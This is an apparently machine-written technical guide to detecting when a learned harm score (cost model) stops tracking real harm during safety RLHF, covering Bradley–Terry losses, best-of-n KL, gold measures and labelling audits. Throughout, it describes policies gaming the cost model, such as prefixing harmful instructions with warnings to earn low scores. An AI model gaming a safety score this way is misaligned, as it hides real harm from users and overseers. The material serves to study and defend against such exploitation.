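# How to measure when a learned harm score stops tracking real harm during training

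## What a cost model is and how its score can part from real harm

A cost model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number for how harmful the response is. A lower number means a safer response, and zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. Developers train the cost model on human judgments of harm, then train the language model to produce responses that score low. The cost model replaces human judges in this second stage because training produces far more responses than people could read.

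The score is an imperfect estimate of harm. A language model trained hard to lower it may produce less harmful responses, or responses whose harm the cost model misses. The score looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a second, more trustworthy measurement of harm. The general problem, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is known as Goodhart's law.

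*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, proposed training two separate networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Before that, developers usually asked annotators for one overall preference between two responses, but for some prompts there is no good way to choose. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately.

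### From comparisons to a score

Both networks learn mainly from preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two responses to it, and an annotator's choice between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics involved, that people find comparing answers much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden positive strength p, and that response A wins against response B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, derives the form in common use by writing each strength as e raised to a score. For harm, where "winning" means being the more harmful of the two, this gives:

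P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here C is the cost. Equal costs give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability, as Lambert notes. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would change no probability either. Scores learned only from pairs can therefore be used to rank two answers to the same prompt, but not to determine whether either answer is safe, and their average over many prompts means little.

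### The loss and its zero point

Dai and colleagues fixed this with a second kind of label. Their crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, ranging from hate speech to child abuse. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. Each pair in the harm data therefore records which response is more harmful and whether each one is safe or unsafe, and both can have the same label.

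The cost model itself is a copy of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes a loss. For a pair in which a is the more harmful response and b the less harmful one, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a)·C(a)) − log σ(s(b)·C(b))

The sign s equals +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and training averages the loss over the whole dataset. (Readers of the original should watch the notation. It uses the subscript w, for "win", and in the harm data the winner is the more harmful response.)

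The first term is the pairwise Bradley–Terry term, which shrinks as a's cost rises above b's. The other two are classification terms, which shrink when harmful responses get positive costs and harmless responses get negative ones. If a is harmful and b is harmless, with costs of +1 and −1, the pairwise term is 0.13 and each classification term is 0.31, for a total of about 0.75. Adding three points to both costs, making them +4 and +2, leaves the pairwise term at 0.13 because it depends only on the difference between them. But the harmless response now has a positive cost, so its classification term rises to 2.13 and the total triples to about 2.27. Training therefore pushes the scores back down, which keeps zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless responses.

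Dai and colleagues explain why these extra terms fit with the pairwise one. They imagine a virtual response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. A harmful response a should be judged more harmful than the virtual one, and under Bradley–Terry the probability of that is σ(C(a) − 0), or σ(C(a)). A harmless response b should be judged less harmful, with probability σ(0 − C(b)), or σ(−C(b)). Both expressions have the form σ(s·C), which also appears in the classification terms. A safe or unsafe label therefore amounts to one more preference pair, in which the labeled response is compared with the virtual one. Nobody has to write the virtual response, since its cost is zero by definition. Because every prompt has its own virtual response with a cost of zero, costs become comparable across prompts.

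In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a larger dataset from the same university, the learned zero fell where annotators put the boundary between safe and unsafe responses (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Annotators graded the safety of responses on a scale where grades of 3 or lower meant unsafe, and a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. This is good evidence that the zero is well placed for the responses those annotators graded, but weaker evidence for the responses a language model will give after further training has pushed it toward low costs.

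### Training a language model against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train a language model. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model. In the last step, the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model in this step the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is a frozen copy from before this step. Most versions of RLHF subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference policy, because a policy that drifts far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

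With a cost model in hand, safety can enter as a constraint:

maximize the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every possible response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, setting the limit at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. But nine responses at −3 and one at +10 average −1.7, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the cost model scores one response in ten as plainly harmful. A policy can also lower the average without preventing any harm, by moving responses that were already safe from −3 to −5.

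The constraint acts on training through a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is the weight on cost. The policy learns to maximize reward minus λ times the excess of cost over the limit. Alongside the policy, the training procedure keeps updating λ:

log(new λ) = log(λ) + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

The step size α was 0.04 in the later rounds. If λ is 1 and the average cost is two points above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08 at the next update; if the average is two points below, λ falls to about 0.92. Training therefore puts more weight on reducing cost while the policy exceeds the limit, and more on helpfulness once the policy meets it.

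All the costs in this loop come from the cost model. Human labels enter only between rounds, when developers gather new data. If the policy learns to produce harmful responses that score low, the average cost falls, λ shrinks, and training pushes less toward safety even though the harm remains.

### Measuring how hard the policy has been pushed

Optimization pressure is how hard training or selection has pushed the policy toward better scores. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. For each response from the policy, we divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the reference gives it, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's responses, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

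Suppose the reference policy refuses a prompt half the time and complies the other half, and the trained policy refuses it 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training had not changed the policy, the divergence would be zero.

Best-of-n applies pressure without any training. It draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the cost model, and keeps the one with the lowest cost. If four responses cost −2.1, 0.4, −3.0 and 1.2, best-of-4 keeps the one at −3.0. A larger n means more pressure, and the divergence can be calculated from n alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly with n, so applying a lot of pressure this way takes a great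 many samples.

### Three courses that real harm can take

The proxy cost is the score that training or selection pushes down. The gold measure is a stronger judgment of harm that nobody optimizes against, such as human labels, a larger model or an independent judge. The harm rate is the share of responses, on a stated set of prompts, that a given measure classifies as harmful. The gap is the difference between the gold and proxy scores for the same responses, on the same scale. For reward models, Gao and colleagues interpret the corresponding gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and therefore as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy.

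Suppose that 51 of every 100 responses from the reference policy are harmful and 49 are safe. The cost model correctly gives positive costs to 50 of the harmful responses and negative costs to all the safe ones, but it mistakenly gives the remaining harmful response a negative cost. How often best-of-n then selects a harmful response depends on where the misscored one falls among the negative scores. It may be mixed in at random among the safe responses, or it may score lower than all of them.

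| n | KL divergence (nats) | Harm rate by the cost model | Gold harm rate, mistakes mixed in at random | Gold harm rate, mistakes score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 6.3% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | under 0.1% | 2.0% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | under 0.1% | 2.0% | 47.4% |

The average proxy cost of the kept response falls from each row of the table to the next, because the lowest of 64 scores is on average lower than the lowest of 16. As the proxy cost falls, real harm can behave in one of three ways.

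If the cost model made no mistakes, the gold harm rate would equal the cost model's own rate in every row. Optimizing harder against the cost model would then keep reducing harm until none was left.

**Harm levels off.** When the cost model's mistakes are mixed in at random, selection can remove only the harm that the model detects. The share of passing responses that are harmful therefore stays at 2%, however large n becomes.

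**Harm rises again.** When harmful responses that the cost model misjudges score lowest, best-of-n picks one whenever it appears among the draws. With few draws this seldom happens, and avoiding ordinary harm matters more. With 64 draws it happens nearly half the time. The turning point, the amount of pressure at which the gold harm rate is lowest, is n = 6. By n = 64 the policy is almost as harmful as at the start, while the cost model flags almost nothing. The gap between the gold harm rate and the rate flagged by the cost model has grown from one percentage point to 47.

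Only the renewed rise is overoptimization in the strict sense, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as a regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. In practice, usage is looser and includes plateaus. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias write elsewhere that performance under overoptimization can plateau or degrade, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a curve of true preference that saturates or decreases.

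The strict definition separates two findings, but the proxy is already misleading when real harm levels off, even though harm has not risen. The proxy cost keeps falling during the plateau, and a developer who watches only the proxy will conclude that the policy is getting safer. Any helpfulness the policy loses during that time brings no reduction in harm.

Gao and colleagues measured the renewed decline in experiments with reward models for general instruction-following. It is well established that a score can diverge from its target in this way, but whether cost models for harm do so, and at what optimization pressure, has to be measured separately.

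### Why a test set cannot settle the matter

Testing a cost model on held-back labelled responses before using it may not reveal how much harm will result. In the invented example, the model gets 99% of these responses right with either kind of mistake, but the harm rate at n = 64 is 2% in one case and 47% in the other.

A reward model's accuracy is always relative to a particular set of responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the model ranks two responses in the same order as the true reward does, for pairs drawn from a stated distribution. Benchmarks draw their pairs from a fixed collection, but training applies the model only to responses from the current policy. When those responses differ substantially from the benchmark's, the benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

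Training a policy against a cost model can make the model's score differ from real harm. Liu and colleagues describe the mechanism as a shift in the distribution of responses, since the optimized policy may favour responses that were rare or absent in the labelled data. Gao and colleagues give response length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any the annotators saw. Similarly, if harmless responses in a cost model's training data usually opened with a warning, the model could learn to give a low harm score to any response that opens with one, and the policy could learn to put a warning in front of harmful instructions. A test set collected before the policy was trained would contain few or no such responses.

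The accuracy figures in *Safe RLHF* are consistent with this. The first cost model classified 95.6% of its test responses correctly. For the next round, Dai and colleagues generated responses with the newly trained policy, added prompts from red-teaming (a deliberate search for prompts that draw out harm), and trained a second cost model on this data. Its accuracy was 84.5%, and the third model's was 85.9%. The new prompts may explain much of the drop, so it is hard to say how much the changed policy contributed, but no one could have predicted the lower figures from the first test set.

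Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A cost model with excellent test accuracy might therefore barely reduce harm during a normal training run, even if the policy never exploits it.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied safety judges, models that return the probability that a response is harmful. They write that existing evaluations of one commercial type of judge score a fixed set of outputs, and so cannot detect a failure that appears only under optimization. Throughout training, their own test tracks the harm that the judge misses, measuring its amount separately from its share of the remaining harm. Finding out which course a policy takes means scoring its own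 responses with both the proxy and the gold measure at several amounts of optimization pressure, starting from the reference policy.

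## Choosing the gold measure of harm

A gold measure only has to be more accurate than the cost model on the responses that training produces, and to make different errors. No gold measure is perfect, since human raters disagree with one another and automated judges miss harm too.

The gold measure needs a stated definition of harm and must play no part in the reward. Its training data and base model should differ from the proxy's where possible. It must also judge harm more accurately than the proxy on responses from late in training, because those differ most from the responses the proxy learned from.

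Developers have five main options for the gold measure, including LLM judges and guard classifiers. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade responses. A guard classifier is a model that only labels text as safe or unsafe, usually so that a product can block unsafe text.

| Gold measure | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Harm that every automated judge misses | Small changes in rare harm, without thousands of labels; harm that only an expert would recognize |
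| Larger cost model treated as truth | The exact course of the gap, at as many checkpoints as one likes | Whether the larger model itself tracks harm |
| Second preference model trained on held-out data | Exploitation of errors that come from one particular sample of training data | Errors that both models learned from the same raters or the same base model |
| LLM judge | Harm under a definition that the developer can write out and revise | Harm in areas where such judges are weak, such as financial advice |
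| Guard classifier | Clear cases in its listed categories, cheaply enough to score every response | Harm outside those categories, and harm that the cost model misses for the same reasons |

### Defining harm before measuring it

Two measures that define harm differently can diverge even when the policy exploits neither of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, gives an unusually explicit definition. Its raters graded responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. A refusal with an explanation scored 1, an indirect refusal 2, partial compliance with significant caveats 3, compliance with reservations 4 and full compliance 5. Scores of 3 and above counted as harmful. The raters graded compliance and ignored whether the answer would work, so malicious code that could never run still counted as harmful.

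Lee and colleagues instead asked their judge whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm. Broken malware is arguably harmless by this standard, though it counts as harmful on the five-point scale. If training taught a policy to answer dangerous requests with plausible nonsense, measured harm would fall a great deal under Lee and colleagues' question but not on the five-point scale.

Severity matters as well, because a harm rate that counts all harmful responses equally can fall while severe harm rises. Ji and colleagues sorted harmful responses into three levels. Minor harm is brief, and the person recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

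Changing the definition of harm partway through can by itself produce a gap between the learned score and the gold measure. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper on training models with AI feedback guided by written principles, describes an example. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two responses, which favored flat refusals. For the new comparisons, it told them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of a model trained to be helpful and harmless fell in the later stages of training. The researchers suspected that the model was becoming more evasive because its preference data had been collected under the old instructions. Someone who saw only the curve could have mistaken the drop for a rise in harm.

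### What human labels are worth

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early red-teaming effort at Anthropic. In 38,961 conversations, 324 crowdworkers tried to make a language model say harmful things and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective.

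For 1,000 of the conversations, three other people also rated the attack. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 across the four raters, 0.49 when they reduced the scale to yes or no, and 0.55 when they also dropped the attacker's own rating. A yes-or-no label from people who took no part in the conversation is therefore a better basis for a gold measure than the attacker's own rating on the full scale.

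Another limit is that workers may lack the expertise to judge some harms. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge instructions for a bomb. Workers and researchers may also want different things. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

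Agreement among raters also varies with the model being tested. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses on a five-point harm scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.80 overall, but it ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

Some variation in kappa comes only from how common harm is in the sample. Suppose two raters agree on 98 of 100 responses, and each flags one response that the other passes. If they agree that 49 responses are harmful and 49 are safe, kappa is 0.96. If they agree that one is harmful and 97 are safe, kappa is 0.49. Training that makes harm rare will therefore lower kappa at late checkpoints even when the raters are as careful as before, so it makes sense to report raw agreement alongside kappa.

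### Models in place of raters

Researchers who need many measurements often replace human raters with a large "gold" model and treat its judgments as correct. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with six billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) paired an eight-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of roughly 0.8 to 2.7 billion. All three studies used general preferences rather than harm.

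In this design, the gold model labels the proxy's training data, so any gap between their scores is the proxy's error by definition. This makes the design well suited to studying how the proxy diverges from the gold model as a policy is trained against the proxy, but it gives no evidence that the gold model tracks real harm. A developer could also train a larger cost model on the same human labels as the proxy, but its scores can't be treated as the truth either. If the raters overlooked some kind of harm, both models would learn to overlook it.

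An LLM judge needs no new training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its gold measure was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the one in the dataset. This tested general quality, and LLM judges have a more mixed record on harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LLM judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at explicit harm such as violence. Different judges also gave contrasting verdicts on the same input. If training removes violent content first and leaves bad financial advice behind, an LLM judge will become less reliable during the run.

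Guard classifiers vary even more. In 2024, Ji and colleagues ran several on their own dataset and measured recall, the share of harmful responses that a classifier flags. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 59%, Llama Guard 2 flagged 87%, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5%. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's service covered five broad categories and the dataset has 19. The researchers' own classifier flagged 94%, but it had been trained on the same kind of data.

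*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most discouraging result for automated judges. The team attacked four open models with harmful requests, kept the responses that one automated judge had called harmful, and collected 6,642 human labels for them. People called only 1,437 of these responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

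Two features of that study limit how well its results apply to safety training. One judge had already labelled every response in the sample harmful, so the sample contains many cases that are hard for judges, and accuracy on ordinary responses would be higher. Two of the five attack methods also used a judge to search for responses that it would call harmful, which favors false alarms. Safety training instead pushes a policy toward responses that a judge will call safe, including harmful ones that the judge misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has no human labels for responses that the judge passed, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm the judge missed.

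### Testing a candidate

A developer who keeps the gold measure out of the reward can still easily optimize for it by using it to pick the best of 20 checkpoints, set the penalty weight or decide when to stop training. Each of these choices selects for a good gold score, much as best-of-n selects for a good proxy score. These choices need a separate judge or separate prompts, so that the final measurement uses a score that nobody has selected for.

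Choosing a gold measure from a different developer does not ensure that its errors are independent of the proxy's. Lee and colleagues tested a commercial judge on 267 responses that humans had labeled harmful, and it passed 30 of them with high confidence. The guard classifier Llama-Guard-3 missed 10.9% of the harmful responses at a comparable setting, so it would have missed about 3 of those 30 if its errors were unrelated to the judge's. It missed 15, and another guard classifier, WildGuard, missed 16. Any developer with a few hundred labeled harmful responses can repeat this check by multiplying the number of proxy misses by the candidate gold measure's miss rate and comparing the result with the number of responses both missed.

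The candidate must also be accurate on responses from late in training, where a proxy's accuracy can fall sharply. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* divided the responses that a policy produced during training by whether they contained any token that was unexpected given the preference data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs without unexpected tokens, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs with them. The share of responses with unexpected tokens grew as training went on.

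A gold model is also a neural network, so its scores can stop tracking real harm during training too. To check for this, people can label responses from the last checkpoints, and both the proxy and the candidate gold model can be scored against those labels. The comparison should report the share of harmful responses that each measure catches and the share of harmless ones that it flags. Accuracy is not enough, because a judge that calls every response safe is 99% accurate when 1% of responses are harmful.

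### Two early designs from Anthropic

Bai and colleagues applied the idea of a test set to preference models, their name for reward models. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies against the "train" model and scored them throughout training with the "test" model. The policies and test models each came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, which gave 49 combinations in each of two sets of experiments. Every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model in one set and against a preference model of its own size in the other.

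Scores learned from pairwise comparisons have no fixed zero, so Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a common held-out dataset. The adjusted scores from the train and test models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model scored the policy higher than the test model did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

The dataset in this experiment combined about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons with 44,000 from red-teaming, and a single score covered both, so the divergence could come from either. The researchers also capped responses at 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, which leaves little room for detailed harmful instructions. They warned that the two models might fail in the same places. Both models learned from the same crowdworkers, so the design can detect a policy that exploits chance patterns in one half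 of the data, but not one that exploits a mistake the raters share. The later divergence is therefore best read as a lower bound on how far the score departs from what it is meant to measure.

*Constitutional AI* used a measure of harm alone. The team fine-tuned a language model with a squared-error loss to predict the 0-to-4 rating of each red-teaming conversation from the full conversation. The prediction is called the absolute harmfulness score because it grades one conversation at a time instead of comparing two responses. For each training checkpoint, the team averaged the score over 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked, held-out red-team prompts.

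By this score, a model that Anthropic trained only for helpfulness became more harmful during training. The model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became steadily less harmful, as did the two versions trained with AI feedback. But in the crowdworkers' comparisons under the new instructions, the helpful-and-harmless model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, most likely because the crowdworkers penalized evasion and the score does not.

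According to the paper, the score may be poorly calibrated because each worker used the scale differently. The ratings also measure how successful attackers felt, which is not quite the same as how harmful the response was. The rated conversations supplied comparisons for Anthropic's harmlessness preference models too, so the score and the reward probably miss some of the same harms. Still, a developer today would follow the same plan of scoring every checkpoint on a fixed set of held-out prompts, with a scorer that is never used in the reward.

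### How many human labels a comparison takes

Well-trained policies produce little harm, and small rates are expensive to compare. Suppose the true harm rate is 1.5% at one checkpoint and 0.5% at another. The number of independent responses needed from each is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. The squared sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.01975 and the denominator is 0.0001, so n is about 1,550 responses per checkpoint. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more responses, about 7,750 per checkpoint to distinguish 1.5% from 1.0%, which makes it hard to locate a turning point exactly.

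The formula assumes that every response is independent of the others. Reinforcement learning usually draws several responses to each prompt, and if one of them is harmful the rest are more likely to be. The design effect measures how much this inflates the requirement:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the intra-prompt correlation, which is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts and 1 if they always share a label. With 8 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so each checkpoint needs about 4,800 labels instead of 1,550, spread over 600 prompts. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and a developer should estimate the correlation from a first batch of labels.

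Adding responses to the same prompts soon stops helping. *Constitutional AI* averaged scores over 16,384 responses at each checkpoint, but they came from 64 prompts. With the same correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 77.5, and those responses would measure harm on red-team prompts in general about as precisely as 211 independent ones. When human labels are scarce, labeling one response to each of 1,550 prompts is better than labeling eight responses to each of 600. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint also helps, because differences between easy and hard prompts then partly cancel out.

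Rater error further increases the required sample size. If raters catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, the observed rates in the example become 2.3% and 1.4%. The difference is smaller and there is more noise, so the number of independent responses needed rises from 1,550 to about 3,700. Even without accounting for rater error, ten checkpoints at 4,800 labels each would take 48,000 labels, about seven times as many as *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected in total.

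### Spending fewer labels with a stratified audit

To reduce human labeling, a developer can have the proxy and an independent judge score every response at a checkpoint, and use human labels where they are most informative. The developer sorts the responses into groups, called strata, according to the two verdicts, and people label a random sample from each stratum. To estimate the overall harm rate, the developer multiplies each stratum's human-labeled harm rate by its share of all responses and adds the results.

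Suppose that 600 labels are available for one checkpoint, with one response per prompt:

| Stratum | Share of all responses | Labels | Harmful | Contribution to the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 95% | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy passes, judge flags | 4% | 190 | 38 (20%) | 0.8 points |
| Proxy flags | 1% | 60 | 36 (60%) | 0.6 points |

The estimated harm rate is 1.4%. Without the weights, it would be 12.3% (74 of 600 responses), because the sample deliberately contains a far higher share of suspicious responses than the policy produces. The row for responses that the proxy passes and the judge flags also gives a direct estimate of missed harm.

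If 0.1% of the responses that both models pass are truly harmful, this design estimates the overall harm rate with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 3,400 labels to do as well. But the reduction in labels depends on that stratum being almost free of harm, and finding no harm in 350 labels does not prove that it is. The true rate there could still be as high as about 0.86%, because the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of labels. The stratum holds 95% of the responses, so a rate that high would add 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate.

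Splitting the large stratum, the responses that both models pass, into refusals and substantive answers narrows the uncertainty. Most of these responses will be refusals, which are quick to recognize and rarely harmful, so most of the labels should go to the substantive answers. The developer should never skip this stratum, because it contains all the harm that both models miss. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its harmful verdicts that humans confirm. This removes false alarms but does not count the harmful responses that the judge missed.

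A human audit can also change the size of a result considerably. Lee and colleagues used one and found that their reference judges' estimates of the harm missed by the training judge were seven to nine times too high.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes a well-documented audit of this sort. Its sample of 500 responses covered five models, each with and without the defense, plus two kinds of attack. The LLM judge and the human annotators both labeled 271 responses safe and 183 unsafe. The judge flagged 43 that the annotators labeled safe and passed 3 that they labeled unsafe. *SARSteer* concludes that the judge's attack success rates are upper bounds on the true ones, which is reasonable with harm in 37% of the sample.

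Without human correction, the same judge would be nearly useless for tracking rare harm. It flagged 98.4% of the harmful responses but also 13.7% of the harmless ones. If those rates carried over to a policy whose true harm rate fell from 1.5% to 0.5%, the judge's reported rate would fall only from 15.0% to 14.1%. A developer also can't measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to the whole run, because the policy may be learning to produce the responses that the judge gets wrong. Each checkpoint used to support the conclusion needs its own audit.

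### Blinding raters and mixing checkpoints

Raters who know that a response comes from a late checkpoint may expect it to be safe and read it less closely. Ganguli and colleagues assigned crowdworkers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were using. The annotators for *SARSteer* did not see the model's identity, whether the defense was on, or the judge's verdict. An audit of training checkpoints should hide the checkpoint, the learned harm score, the judge's verdict and the stratum from raters.

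Each batch should also contain responses from all the checkpoints in random order, and every rater should see a similar mix. Raters get tired and their standards shift over time. If they label the early checkpoints in the first week and the late ones in the third, changes in the raters will be confounded with changes in the policy. Repeating a few responses from earlier batches, without marking them as repeats, shows whether standards have changed. The proportion of suspicious responses should also stay constant across batches, since people who have just read many dangerous answers may judge a borderline one more leniently.

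Blinding has limits because raters can recognize some heavily trained policies by their style. *Constitutional AI* describes over-trained models that told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most red-team prompts, and a rater would soon learn to spot that phrase. Comparing new labels with old ones can also mislead. Anthropic changed both its instructions to raters and its labeling suppliers between the two 2022 papers, and its researchers thought the new instructions might explain some of the differences in their results. It is safer to relabel some of the reference policy's responses in the same batch as each new checkpoint's than to rely on their old labels.

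## Choosing the axis of optimization pressure

A developer plots the gold measure against optimization pressure to find where harm stops falling with the proxy cost. The horizontal axis can show the number of samples, the KL divergence, a penalty weight, the step count or a cost limit. The same experiment can look quite different depending on which one is used.

### Counting samples in best-of-n

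Best-of-n has the simplest axis, because the developer sets the pressure by choosing n. To derive the KL formula, give every response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of reference responses that the proxy scores worse. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), since any of the n draws can be the best and the other n − 1 must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, and log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws:

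KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result does not depend on the prompt or the cost model, but the derivation assumes that the same response almost never comes up twice. The last column of the table shows what happens when this assumption fails, for a prompt with only two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer, that are equally likely.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Exact KL with two equally likely responses |
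|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats, so it suits only modest optimization pressure.

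Researchers long treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, and newer work such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as one. In the two-response example, best-of-16 already refuses almost every time, so drawing more samples changes almost nothing. The most the policy can move on a prompt, in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the best-scoring response. If a policy gives one stock refusal 90% of the time and the cost model scores that refusal lowest, no value of n can move the policy more than 0.11 nats on that prompt.

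This matters for harm, because safety-trained models often refuse in nearly identical words. The formula would put such a policy at 5.91 nats for n = 1,000 when it has hardly moved. Beirami and colleagues offer a correction that uses ε, the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n selected:

KL estimate = (1 − ε)^n · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · log([1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε)

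The developer averages this over the selected responses. In the two-response example, the average is 0.50 nats at n = 4, closer to the exact value of 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. When ε is much smaller than 1/n, the estimate and the formula agree.

### Getting every n from one pool

Running best-of-n separately for each n would waste most of the samples. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a question-answering model that browses the web, gives an unbiased estimator that recovers every smaller n from one pool. Draw N responses to a prompt and sort them by proxy score from worst to best, which for a cost means from highest to lowest. The response in position i is the best of a random subset of size n with probability:

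weight of response i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator is the number of subsets in which response i is best, because the other n − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 worse responses. The expected gold score of best-of-n is the sum of each response's gold score times its weight.

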